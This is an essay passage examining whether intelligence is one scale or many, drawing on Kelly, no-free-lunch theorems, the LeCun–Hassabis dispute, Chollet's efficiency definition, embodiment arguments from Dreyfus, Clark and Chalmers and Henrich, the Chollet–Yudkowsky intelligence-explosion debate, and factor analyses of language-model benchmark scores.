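Machines need not resemble people in any of this, and researchers have run separate factor analyses on the scores of AI systems. The argument that there is no single scale of machine intelligence began from more general considerations. The writer Kevin Kelly made the best-known popular version of it in a 2017 essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his site The Technium.

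Kelly asks the reader to rank animals such as a gorilla, an octopus, a parrot and a squirrel by intelligence, but nobody has a measure for doing so. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could, but it combines this ability with others that are much weaker. Kelly thinks of a mind as a mixture of many types of thinking, each with its own range, and concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. He expects AI to produce many unfamiliar kinds of mind, much as aircraft introduced a way of flying that no bird uses.

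Kelly also argues from engineering that a device that does everything, like a Swiss Army knife, does nothing especially well, because improving a design in one respect makes it worse in another. After two hundred years of industry, machines as a class outdo people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. He predicts that in thought, too, "no one entity will do all we do better".

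*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on Princeton CITP's technology policy blog, accepts that intelligence may have many dimensions but argues that comparison is still meaningful. Playing centre field in baseball takes running, throwing, hitting accurately and hitting with power. There may be no correct way to combine these skills into one score, but every major-league centre fielder is far better at the job than the post's author because each is better at every skill. The post predicts that machines will overtake people in one dimension after another, with no single moment at which they become smarter.

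One reader objected in the comments that people know and can measure the components of playing centre field, whereas nobody has an agreed list of the components of intelligence. Without such a list, it is hard to declare a machine superior in every respect. The lack of a list is just as much a problem for Kelly, who cannot show that some human ability will always be beyond machines without saying which one.

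### No free lunch

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published the "no free lunch" theorems, which establish a mathematical trade-off similar to Kelly's. If a search method does better than average on some problems, it must do correspondingly worse on others when performance is averaged over all possible problems. The same reasoning applies to prediction, as a small example shows.

Suppose a program sees two days of weather, each either wet or dry, and has to predict the third. Eight three-day sequences are possible. Each pair of days can be followed by a wet day or a dry one, so any prediction is right for one sequence and wrong for the other. Every rule therefore gets four of the eight right, whether it predicts the same weather as the day before or the opposite.

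But the calculation treats all eight sequences as equally likely, and in real weather they are not. In a climate where each day resembles the one before 80% of the time, "same as yesterday" is right 80% of the time and the opposite rule only 20%. The theorem remains true, but the sequences on which the better rule fails are rare. A mind suited to the regularities of the actual world can therefore outperform another across a huge range of real problems and do worse on problems that nobody will ever meet.

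Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist who used the theorem to argue against superintelligence in a 2017 essay now on The Intrinsic Perspective, acknowledges this limitation and relies instead on a looser principle from biology. No organism could withstand heat better than bacteria from deep-sea vents, survive more than a tardigrade (a very tough microscopic animal) and hunt better than a pack of orcas, because adapting to one way of life makes an organism less suited to others. Hoel thinks the same applies to minds, and that specialists will always outcompete a generalist. He wrote that no one brain or network could play perfect Go, tell a funny story and bluff at poker, among other things. In a later note he stood by the principle, but conceded that single AI systems had since become good at many tasks at once and said he now expected human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime.

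A reader replied to Hoel that humans are better than lizards at many things despite the no-free-lunch theorems. There may be a frontier where any gain in one ability requires a loss in another, but humans could be far from it. Similarly, the speed of light limits how fast anything can move, but many machines still move faster than people.

*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post by a writer known as Kaura, explains why humans might fall so far short. Many of the compromises in the human brain come from biology rather than from the nature of thought. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and neurons cannot get much smaller without firing at random. Evolution also shaped the brain for getting along in a group, which sometimes rewards being likeable over being right. An artificial system has none of these constraints, although it will have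 others. Software can also rearrange itself for each task, so the brain's permanent trade-offs may be only temporary in a program. Human scores on different tests also tend to rise together, whereas they should correlate negatively if being better at one thing made people worse at others.

The effect of trade-offs also depends on how much computing power is available. A specialist will usually beat a generalist with the same computing power, because it can devote everything to one task. But a generalist with a thousand times as much may well win, and the scaling view holds that developers can keep adding more. Kelly's maxim that one cannot optimise everything at once is true however much computing power a system has, but it gives no reason to think that the compromises leave machines less capable than humans.

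### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue against a single scale because turning many abilities into one number requires choices that they see no principled way to settle. Somebody has to divide thinking into types of task, measure performance on each and decide how much each one counts. This argument does not depend on trade-offs.

The choice of weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose one system scores 90 in calculation and 40 in conversation, while another scores 50 and 70. With equal weights, the first leads 65 to 60. If conversation counts twice as much as calculation, the second leads by about 63 to 57. Using human abilities as the standard does not solve this problem, because it favours whatever people happen to be good at. Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why the standard should not be apes, which are bad at spelling but presumably also have general intelligence.

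How much this matters depends on how strongly the abilities are correlated. As they acknowledge, a single number loses a lot of information when the correlations are weak. If the abilities rise and fall together, most reasonable weightings will give similar rankings, so the choice between them will be arbitrary but fairly harmless.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence", one whose strengths and weaknesses are combined differently from those of people. They expect even the most capable systems to fail sometimes at tasks that look obvious. Image classifiers, programs that label pictures, can already give the wrong label after a tiny change that no person would notice. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see, although critics have taken such errors as proof that a classifier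 never understood the picture. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

On this view, neither mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle nor scoring high on an IQ test shows how a system compares with humans overall. IQ tests work for people because those who are good at puzzles tend to have other abilities too, which may not be true of machines. This view is sensible, but it could be used to excuse any failure. A strange error may be weak evidence about a system's other abilities and still be a very good reason not to let it drive a car.

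### The quarrel over generality

In December 2025, two of the best-known figures in AI publicly had the same disagreement. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, told a podcast there was "no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and seems general only to humans. For example, he said people play chess badly compared with machines because they lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

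Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every possible environment. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation, so a system that approximates one could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Hassabis also found it more remarkable that humans invented chess than that they play it imperfectly.

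Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, replied in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They doubt that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, but argue that it would not matter if it were, because people with finite time, memory and attention can handle only a minute fraction of all possible problems. Kelly made much the same point in 2017, writing that all computers are equivalent only if one ignores time.

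Both arguments prove less than they seem to. An old laptop with enough extra storage can also, in principle, run any program, so being a Turing machine does not distinguish a powerful mind from a feeble one. It removes one possible barrier to learning but leaves open how long the learning would take. Being able to learn only a "minute fraction" of the possible rules is not a serious limitation either. For example, ten on-off switches have 1,024 possible settings, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules for assigning yes or no to each setting, a number with 309 digits. Almost all of these rules are patternless lists of answers that nobody would want to learn, so a mind could miss nearly every one and still learn everything useful.

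LeCun's explanation that people are bad at chess because they lack speed and memory also fits the scaling view fairly well, since engineers can add both to a machine. If this shortage limits people, a system with more speed and memory should do better wherever the same shortage matters, whether or not anyone calls the system general.

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to build specialist systems instead of aiming for generality. Their main example is AlphaFold, a DeepMind system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which made large gains by concentrating on one scientific problem. Training a single model on many tasks can help when the tasks are related, but it can also make the model worse at some of them, which is called negative transfer. They do not expect a system that both predicts protein shapes and folds laundry to match the best specialist at either task. They allow an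 exception for a system that develops specialised parts inside itself, as some large models already do by sending each query to a subset of their weights. This exception is large, because a company could put a thousand specialists behind one interface and its users would have something that behaves like a generalist.

They propose an ambitious goal called "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". Such a system could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. The proposal does not define "useful". LeCun and Hassabis disagree about the word "general" and about how to build such systems, but both describe a future in which machines can surpass people at anything people do.

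### Efficiency as the thing measured

Goldfeder and colleagues would judge a system by how quickly it learns new tasks instead of how many it can already do. They describe their proposal as closest to one that the AI researcher François Chollet made in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Chollet defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks, taking three things into account:

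- priors, meaning the knowledge a system has before it starts learning
- experience, meaning how much practice or data it receives
- generalisation difficulty, meaning how far the tasks differ from anything it has practised.

On this definition, a system is more intelligent if it reaches the same level of skill with less built-in knowledge and less practice. Suppose two programs start with equivalent knowledge and reach the same standard in an unfamiliar card game, one after 20 hands and the other after 20 million. The first is far more intelligent, although a spectator watching them play afterwards could not tell them apart.

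In arguments about scaling, efficiency is usually a means to a more capable system, because developers can use the computation they save to build one. Chollet instead measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns from experience, not by how efficiently it uses computation. A chip a thousand times as fast would shorten the slow learner's training but would not make it more intelligent, because the learner would still need 20 million hands. AlphaZero mastered Go through sheer volume of practice, so it had extraordinary skill but not extraordinary intelligence in Chollet's sense.

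Unlike scores, this definition separates systems that learn quickly from systems that have only practised. A fast learner can cope with a situation its designers did not foresee, while a system that has only practised may not. But people who worry about powerful machines, or hope for them, mostly care about what a machine can do. If a developer can afford the 20 million hands, the slow learner wins just as much money at cards. The definition also still has the problem of weighting, since someone has to choose the range of tasks. If a system picks up languages quickly and physical skills slowly, there is again more than one reasonable way to average the two.

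### Better at everything, without a scale

Even if Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that no single scale exists, Kelly's prediction that no one system will do everything better than humans does not follow. The invented figures below compare two systems on three tasks.

| Task | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Digits repeated correctly after one hearing | 7 | 700 |
| Faults found in a computer program in an hour | 3 | 30 |
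| Words of a new language learned in a day | 40 | 50 |

The rows have different units, and the table gives no way to convert between digits and words. System B is still better at all three tasks, so it comes out ahead however much weight each one gets, which mathematicians call dominance. But the table doesn't determine how much better B is overall. Its advantage is a hundredfold in the first row, tenfold in the second and only 25% in the third. The average of those ratios is about 37 if the rows count equally, but only about 2.3 if language learning counts for 98% and the other two for 1% each. The table therefore doesn't justify saying that B is 37 times as intelligent as A.

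A single exception is enough to end dominance, however. If B learned 30 words a day instead of 50, it would no longer dominate, and someone who cared mainly about languages could reasonably prefer A. Exceptions are easier to find on a longer list of tasks, so Kelly's prediction may hold for a long time if the list includes everything that any human can do. It is much less likely to hold for a shorter list, such as the tasks involved in running a laboratory or writing software.

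A system can also have great power without dominating others, because winning a contest depends on being better at the particular abilities that decide it. Squirrels are better than people at remembering acorns, but this has never let them dominate people. Kaura's example in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* is the tardigrade, which could survive disasters that would wipe out humanity. People could still clear a square kilometre of tardigrades if they wanted to, and tardigrades could not do the same to people.

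The many-abilities view counts more strongly against the idea that speed raises intelligence as a whole. If system A ran ten times as fast, it might find 30 faults in an hour instead of three. It might also learn more words in a day, if its teacher could keep up. But it would probably still repeat only seven digits, because extra speed does not increase how much it can hold in mind.

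## The case that thinking depends on a body and surroundings

Most people can hold only a handful of digits in mind, but with pencil and paper they can multiply two ten-digit numbers. Defenders of the embodiment view think much of human ability also depends on the body, tools and other people.

The term "embodiment" covers three arguments. Some philosophers hold that skill and meaning come from having a body. Others hold that part of a person's thinking happens in tools, writing and other people. François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficient learning, argues that surroundings limit what any brain can achieve. These arguments have very different consequences for machines, and someone could accept one and reject the others.

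### Skill without rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), made the best-known case that intelligence needs a body. AI researchers at the time were mostly trying to turn what people know into facts and rules for a computer to follow. Dreyfus thought this would fail because skilled people do not work from rules. A learner driver follows instructions slowly and awkwardly. Later, the driver's body responds smoothly to situations that no instruction covered. Dreyfus thought practice had replaced the rules with something more flexible, not that the driver was still following them unconsciously.

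Dreyfus said the same of perception. Someone who reaches for water and drinks milk by mistake tastes neither for a moment, and recognises the milk only after guessing what sort of thing it is. People grasp the whole first and use it to interpret the details, whereas a computer of the time had to build up the whole from details it had already identified. Dreyfus traced this ability to a body that is ready to act. To feel silk, for example, a person has to move their hand in a certain way and expect a certain result. He concluded that AI would require an artificial agent with a body, and he did not rule out building one if its parts were sufficiently like human ones.

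One of Dreyfus's objections was about speed, because a robot playing ping-pong has to finish its calculations before the ball arrives. Faster chips help directly with that, but not with the problem he considered deeper, which is knowing what is relevant. *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 2007) gives the example of betting on a horse. Gamblers usually look at the horse's age, jockey and past results, but they can also see that an allergy to goldenrod might matter. Marvin Minsky, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, suggested giving programs descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, with the relevant facts listed in each. Dreyfus replied that a program would need a further description to recognise which situation it was in, another to choose that description, and so on without end.

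Dreyfus was right about hand-written rules. Neural networks, which learn from examples instead, have succeeded where those rules failed, but they have done so without bodies. In 1972 Dreyfus cited speech recognition as evidence, because machines could distinguish only 20 to 100 sound patterns and nobody knew how to build one that took dictation from any speaker. Ordinary phones now do this, which shows that a machine can acquire a flexible alternative to rules from recordings.

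*The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) defends a revised version of the objection. It accepts that transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, can pick out relevant context, but argues that they calculate relevance without caring about anything. This may matter a great deal to whether a machine understands what it writes, but it is harder to see why it would limit what the machine can do if the calculation leads to the same answers.

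Dreyfus later took a stricter position. He thought a machine could learn to act intelligently in the human world only if it had a model of a body much like a human's, with similar needs, pleasures, pains and ways of moving, because otherwise nothing would matter to it the way it does to people. If he was right, a disembodied mind could not cope with human affairs, however fast it thought. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) also treats the body's limits and energy use as part of what intelligence is, though it concedes that this is more contested than the claim that symbols need a connection to the world.

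### Building from the bottom up

The roboticist Rodney Brooks reached a related view through engineering. Most robots of the 1980s planned their movements from an internal map, which went out of date whenever their surroundings changed. Brooks instead built robots that kept checking their sensors, on the principle that "the best model of the world is the world itself". He thought perception and movement were necessary for higher intellect, so researchers should start with simple creatures and work upwards. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he supported this by noting that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could see and move about well, but only a tiny fraction of that time to add human reasoning. He inferred that reasoning is fairly easy once perception and movement are in place.

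Dreyfus called this an important advance but pointed out that the robots responded only to fixed features of their surroundings and did not learn. Because the same few features always mattered, the robots never had to work out what was relevant. Brooks later joined a project to build a humanoid robot called Cog, but according to Dreyfus, the project achieved none of its goals.

AI has since developed in nearly the opposite order. Language models learned to write essays and computer programs before anyone had built a robot that could tidy an ordinary house. Brooks may have been right that perception and movement are harder to build, but they do not have to come first. Someone who believes thinking depends on a body can answer that people with bodies wrote the text the models learned from, so the models may benefit from those people's experience without having any of their own. This is a good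 reason to think bodies were once necessary, but it doesn't show that a machine needs one now, since the text already exists.

### Learning from text alone

Yann LeCun makes a milder demand, that AI learn from the physical world as well as from text. At Davos in January 2026, he said that training on text alone will never reach human-level intelligence because "We need the real world" (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). He said language models succeed because "language is easy" by comparison. They could pass the bar exam and write code, but there were still no domestic robots and no cars that could drive themselves everywhere. He thinks language models lack a world model, an internal means of predicting what will happen next and what an action will cause. Someone who can foresee that a glass pushed off a table will fall can plan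 to avoid it. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, hopes to develop such models from video by predicting what happens to objects rather than the colour of every pixel.

LeCun's argument is mainly about data. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reports that he also favours embodied learning, but a program that ran on a server and learned from video would already answer much of his objection. It would not answer Dreyfus's at all, because the program would still have no needs. LeCun's argument therefore rules out a human-level mind trained without sensory data, but it allows for a disembodied one.

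The argument also applies to fewer systems than it once did, since many leading models now learn from images and sound as well as text. A model that writes a program, runs it and reads the error message is also learning what its actions cause, though only inside a computer. Experiments are needed to find out how much models can learn about the physical world from text alone, and some cognitive scientists expect them to learn little. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a proposal by Yildirim and Paul to credit models with only "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that allow useful predictions without human-like understanding.

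LeCun's standard is human-level intelligence, which includes everything people do with their hands and eyes. A system could fall short of that standard and still surpass people at work that involves little contact with physical things. Kahn noted that AI had begun to tackle conjectures nobody had proved, and AI has since advanced much further in mathematics. Without a good world model, such a system could still be extremely powerful in some fields, though it could be unreliable in others.

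### Thinking outside the head

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argue that thinking can extend outside the head. In the computer game Tetris, for example, players fit falling shapes into gaps. Imagining a shape turned through 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Turning it on the screen with a button takes about 300, including 200 to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not just to move it into place. Clark and Chalmers hold that if a process would count as thinking when it happened inside the head, it should also count when part of it happens outside.

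Clark and Chalmers extend this to beliefs. Inga remembers that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, has written the address in a notebook that he carries everywhere. Both want to see an exhibition and walk to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed the museum was there even before he looked it up, because he uses his notebook as Inga uses her memory. Their conditions are that he consults the notebook constantly, can get at the information easily, trusts it automatically and wrote it down because he had accepted it, though they are less sure that the last is necessary. A library book that Otto had never opened would not qualify.

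One objection is that a person can lose a notebook, whereas the brain is always there. Clark and Chalmers answer that reliability is what counts. Inga's memory also fails when she is asleep or drunk, and nobody concludes that her beliefs disappear. Dreyfus called the theory "contrived, trivial, and irrelevant" because Otto and Inga both rely on stored information, while he thought the most basic human skills use no stored descriptions at all. Both sides reject the idea that the mind is confined to the head, but they agree on little else.

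People rely on some tools only because their thinking is slow or their memory small, and a mind without those weaknesses might not need them. By the Tetris figures, a player whose brain ran ten times as fast would turn a shape mentally in 100 milliseconds. Turning it on the screen would still take 100 milliseconds, plus the time to find and press the button, so the player would do better to stop using the button. That possibility complicates the argument, sometimes drawn from the extended mind, that a faster brain might not achieve much because the notebook would be no faster.

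The theory does not rule out a disembodied mind. Clark and Chalmers imagine a player with a brain implant that turns the shapes, and treat using it as equivalent to pressing the button. By the same reasoning, an engineer could build a notebook, a calculator and a library into the machine that uses them. Chalmers later defended the possibility of an intelligence explosion. But the theory does imply that a mind should be judged by how well the whole system works, including its tools, rather than by its central processor alone.

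### Toddlers and chimpanzees

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that other people are the most important part of a thinker's surroundings. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he attributes human achievement mainly to accumulated culture. Each generation learns what the previous one knew, adds a little and passes it on, until a group has tools and customs that no individual could have invented in a lifetime. In the 1840s, ice trapped two British ships under John Franklin near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, and the entire crew died. The Netsilik people had lived in the area for centuries with the same kind of brain as the sailors, but nobody had taught the sailors how to live there.

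Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, draw a similar distinction. They use "intelligence" to mean what one person's mind can do, and "techne" to mean a broader problem-solving ability that includes the use of technology. A modern engineer can do far more than an equally clever person in the Stone Age could, almost entirely because of techne.

Culture still depends on brains that can absorb it. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested two explanations of what is special about human brains. One is that people have more general intelligence than other apes, in which case young children should outdo apes by a similar margin at everything. The other is that people have a special gift for learning from others, in which case children should be ahead in social tasks but not yet in physical ones. The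 study gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but had never been to school. Each participant spent three to five hours on them over several days. Physical tasks included keeping track of a hidden reward and judging which of two amounts was larger. Social tasks included following somebody's gaze and copying a solution.

| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
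|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching someone else do it | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children and chimpanzees scored the same on physical tasks overall, though chimpanzees were much better with the stick. The children scored about twice as high as either ape species on social tasks, and their lead was greatest in learning by watching. Herrmann and colleagues took this as strong support for the idea that humans evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, which then help children develop their other skills.

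The paper mentions several reasons for caution. Humans designed and ran the tests, and different tasks might have given different results. The children also did better than the apes at three physical tasks about causes, such as locating a reward from the noise of a shaken cup. People might therefore be distinguished by a talent for understanding hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the study shows that a toddler's grasp of the physical world is about as good as that of a much older ape. It cannot show that adult human brains have no advantage beyond social learning.

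These findings count partly against the scaling view, because they suggest that a brilliant mind with nobody to learn from would achieve little, however fast it ran. But they also partly support it, because they suggest that a fairly specific change in the brain gave one species access to a vast store of knowledge, and AI models start with much of that knowledge. A new model has been trained on far more text than any person could read, and every copy starts with the same knowledge. Henrich also argues that larger and better-connected groups develop more complex technology. That favours Bostrom's collective superintelligence, many minds working together, over a single fast mind.

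A defender of Henrich's account can reply that people leave much of what they know unwritten, and that culture advances because people try different things and keep what works. A million copies of one model might all try the same thing. Developers can train or instruct the copies differently, but it is unclear how much of a human society's variety this would reproduce. The cultural argument rules out a mind that does without the knowledge of others, but a mind could still start with that knowledge and add to it faster than people do.

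### Chollet against the intelligence explosion

Chollet argued against the scaling view in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered it almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wrote a shorter and more sympathetic response on the blog Windows On Theory.

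Chollet begins by denying that intelligence can be general. He cites the no-free-lunch theorems and says that an octopus is specialised in being an octopus and a human in being human. Yudkowsky replies that methods can still be more or less general in the world as it is, and illustrates this with a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, a rule devised in the eighteenth century puts the chance of heads next time at:

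(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 5/6 chance that the next flip will be heads. A program that always answered 73% would be perfect for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, but poor for most others. Laplace's rule soon does nearly as well on that coin, and it adapts to the others too. A person is more general still, and would notice if heads and tails alternated. People have also walked on the Moon, though nothing in human evolution involved it. This is a convincing reply to the claim about generality, but it does not show how far above the human level generality can go.

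Chollet next argues that a brain fits a particular body and upbringing. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human company do not develop normal human intelligence. Yudkowsky answers that people learn to drive cars and fly aircraft, which are also unlike the human body. He argues that because human infants nearly always had company, there was no selection pressure for a brain that could develop alone. Engineers might still be able to build one, just as they built cars with wheels although no animal has them. His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that surpassed human knowledge of Go in three days by playing against itself.

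AlphaGo Zero is an impressive example, but it supports Chollet's argument more than Yudkowsky allows. The program had surroundings that matched it, namely a perfect copy of the game and an opponent that improved at exactly its own pace. Both were software, so they could run as fast as the program did, but nobody can supply a perfect copy of a hospital or an economy.

Chollet concludes from this dependence on body and upbringing that improving a brain alone cannot raise intelligence without limit, because the mind, its senses and its surroundings have to develop together. He compares it to trying to raise a factory's output by speeding up the conveyor belt. Yudkowsky accepts that any mind needs some experience, but points out that it might need three days rather than thirty years. Chollet's analogy similarly doesn't show how soon the limit is reached, since a faster belt does raise output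 until another part of the factory becomes the slowest.

Chollet also argues that if the brain were what mattered most, people with the highest IQs would solve problems that had defeated everyone else and gain extraordinary power, which they mostly do not. In an interview clip, AI Podcast's *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he says Einstein achieved what he did because he was a genius who encountered a great problem at the right time, and that he might otherwise have stayed a patent clerk. Chollet thinks many people of similar ability are in that position now.

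Yudkowsky replies that human brains are all nearly the same. Einstein's was not a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster, so his life provides little evidence about a mind that large or fast. A better comparison is between species. Even the cleverest chimpanzees do not build rockets, but that does not show that humans cannot. Humans have transformed the planet with brains roughly three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and in its reply MIRI treats this as proof that differences in intelligence can bring enormous differences in power.

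The comparison refutes the inference from Einstein, but Henrich would object to the conclusion Yudkowsky draws from it. No human reached the Moon alone. One person raised alone differs much less from one chimpanzee than the human species differs from chimpanzees, and culture accounts for much of the additional difference. The gap between the species required both a change in brains and a very long accumulation of culture.

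Barak agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely makes people influential, and mentions the sad life of the child prodigy William James Sidis. He expected programs to reach an IQ of 300, or whatever the maximum is, but did not think this would mean very much. However, he thinks simulating a large population of even average people at high speed would accelerate science, which is a collective form of the scaling view.

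Chollet's central claim is that people's surroundings, rather than their brains, currently limit what they achieve. Someone with great potential ten thousand years ago had no books and a language of perhaps a few thousand words. Today, Chollet argues, most of humanity's intelligence lies outside the brain, in science, computers and institutions, and this civilisation will build superhuman AI. No individual could do it, so he concludes that no individual AI will be able to build its own successor either. Yudkowsky objects that one mind can sometimes beat many. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with the help of four strong players. But chess suits Yudkowsky's point unusually well, because a single player can see the whole board and needs nothing from anybody else.

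He also asks what would happen if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but had only ordinary computers and could run no new physical experiments. He guesses that progress might be 50 times as fast, which implies that only about 2% of the original working time went on things that faster thinking could not shorten. If the true share were 10%, the gain would be less than tenfold. For Chollet to be right that brains were never a significant bottleneck, almost all of the time would have to go on such things, which seems very unlikely for research. But the gain is extremely sensitive to that share, which neither of them measured.

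Finally, Chollet says that self-improving systems are already common and do not explode. Science produces better tools for science, yet in his view physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as in the previous half-century, because each improvement creates a new bottleneck elsewhere. Yudkowsky broadly accepts this about recent science but blames human bureaucracy, and he points to the world economy as a system that has grown exponentially. Barak disagrees with Chollet on this point and thinks scientific progress has accelerated, because physics leads to better computers, which in turn help physicists. The economy disproves Chollet's claim that such systems never grow exponentially in practice, but at 3% a year it takes more than twenty years to double, so it is a poor example of an explosion.

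### A model with tools and users

Chollet criticised the idea of a "brain in jar" that becomes ever more intelligent regardless of its situation. Yudkowsky denied that he or Bostrom had ever believed in one. The description also fits today's AI systems badly, because they can search the web, run programs, keep notes, receive images from cameras and answer questions from millions of people. Whether this satisfies the embodiment view depends on which argument for it is being considered.

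Adding cameras would not have satisfied Dreyfus, who said in 1972 that wheels and mechanical arms would not give a computer a body in the sense he meant. His defenders can say that a system with sensors still has nothing at stake when it drops a cup, however well it performs, so their argument is a weak basis for predicting performance. LeCun's claim is easier to test, because a camera supplies the kind of data he says is missing. If models trained on plenty of video still fail to predict the results of simple actions, he will need to blame their design, which he already argues has to change, rather than their training on text.

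Clark and Chalmers could readily accept a model and its notes as a single extended mind, provided the model consults the notes reliably. Henrich's defenders can say that contact with millions of users is not the same as learning from them. A person may remember a good idea from a conversation for life, but a model's weights normally stay fixed until its developers train it again. According to Kahn, Hassabis listed continuous learning at Davos among the abilities that AI still lacked. Saved notes partly make up for this, but a note is useful only if the model finds it at the right moment.

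This arrangement fits Chollet's view, since he predicted that a system would improve together with its tools and users. His argument then rules out only a mind that improves in isolation, and his disagreement with Yudkowsky is about pace. Much of what surrounds a model that writes software is also software, so both can speed up together, but a model that designs medicines has to be tested on patients, who recover no faster than before.

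## Do the abilities of AI systems rise together?

If intelligence is a single quantity, an AI model that beats another at mathematics should usually beat it at programming and reading comprehension too. Its mathematics score should be much less useful for predicting the other results if intelligence is a set of separate abilities. Hundreds of models have now been tested on the same benchmarks, so researchers can check which pattern holds, using methods that psychologists developed for people.

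### How to look for a common factor

The usual method is principal component analysis. The table gives invented scores, in per cent, for four models on three benchmarks.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| D | 80 | 50 | 80 |

Mathematics correlates at 0.8 with each of the other two benchmarks, and coding correlates with pictures at 0.6. To find the first component, an analyst gives the columns the same average and spread, treats each model as a point in a space with one dimension per benchmark, and finds the direction in which the points are most spread out. Here that direction is close to an average of the three scores. It accounts for 82% of the variance, so most of the table could be reconstructed from each model's position along it.

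The second component is the direction that accounts for most of what is left. In this table it is the gap between coding and pictures, which accounts for 13%. Models B and C are better at coding than expected from their overall level, while A and D are better at pictures.

A large first component is less impressive when there are only a few benchmarks. If K benchmarks all correlate with each other at r, its share of the variance is:

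(1 + (K − 1)r)/K

The first component would explain 25% of the variation in four unrelated benchmarks and 62.5% in four that all correlate with each other at 0.5. In a small sample, chance raises the share further. Researchers allow for this with parallel analysis, which repeats the calculation on random numbers and ignores any component no bigger than chance would produce. Some instead use factor analysis, a related method that counts only the variation benchmarks have in common.

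### One large factor and some small ones

The biggest early study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024), started with 3,862 models from a public repository and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates. The models had taken 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. Their scores rose and fell together, and one general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). Models with more weights tended to score higher on the factor, with diminishing returns. Ilić and Gignac called it "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflected intelligence or merely what the models had learned.

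Studies of newer models have found an even larger factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a leaderboard from July 2026 that included tests of paid professional work. Across 96 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the first component accounted for 79% of the variance. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and no pair correlated negatively. In people, the average correlation between different mental tests is only about 0.45 to 0.50.

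The pattern also appears in creative work. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six creative domains and found that one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance. Removing the part that reasoning scores could predict lowered this only to 76.8%. The result doesn't fully support either side, because it suggests that creative abilities rise together but that something besides reasoning ability connects them.

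Other studies have found several factors. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, examined 29 models on 27 tasks and found three. A later analysis by Aviya Maimon and colleagues found eight across 60 models and 44 benchmarks. Zhu points out that the number depends partly on the rule for deciding which factors to keep, and Maimon's team used a fairly lenient one.

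Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the models that have taken them and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. So a model's rank on one mathematics benchmark predicts its rank in coding nearly as well as its rank on another mathematics benchmark. If abilities were largely separate, the gap between the two correlations should be much larger.

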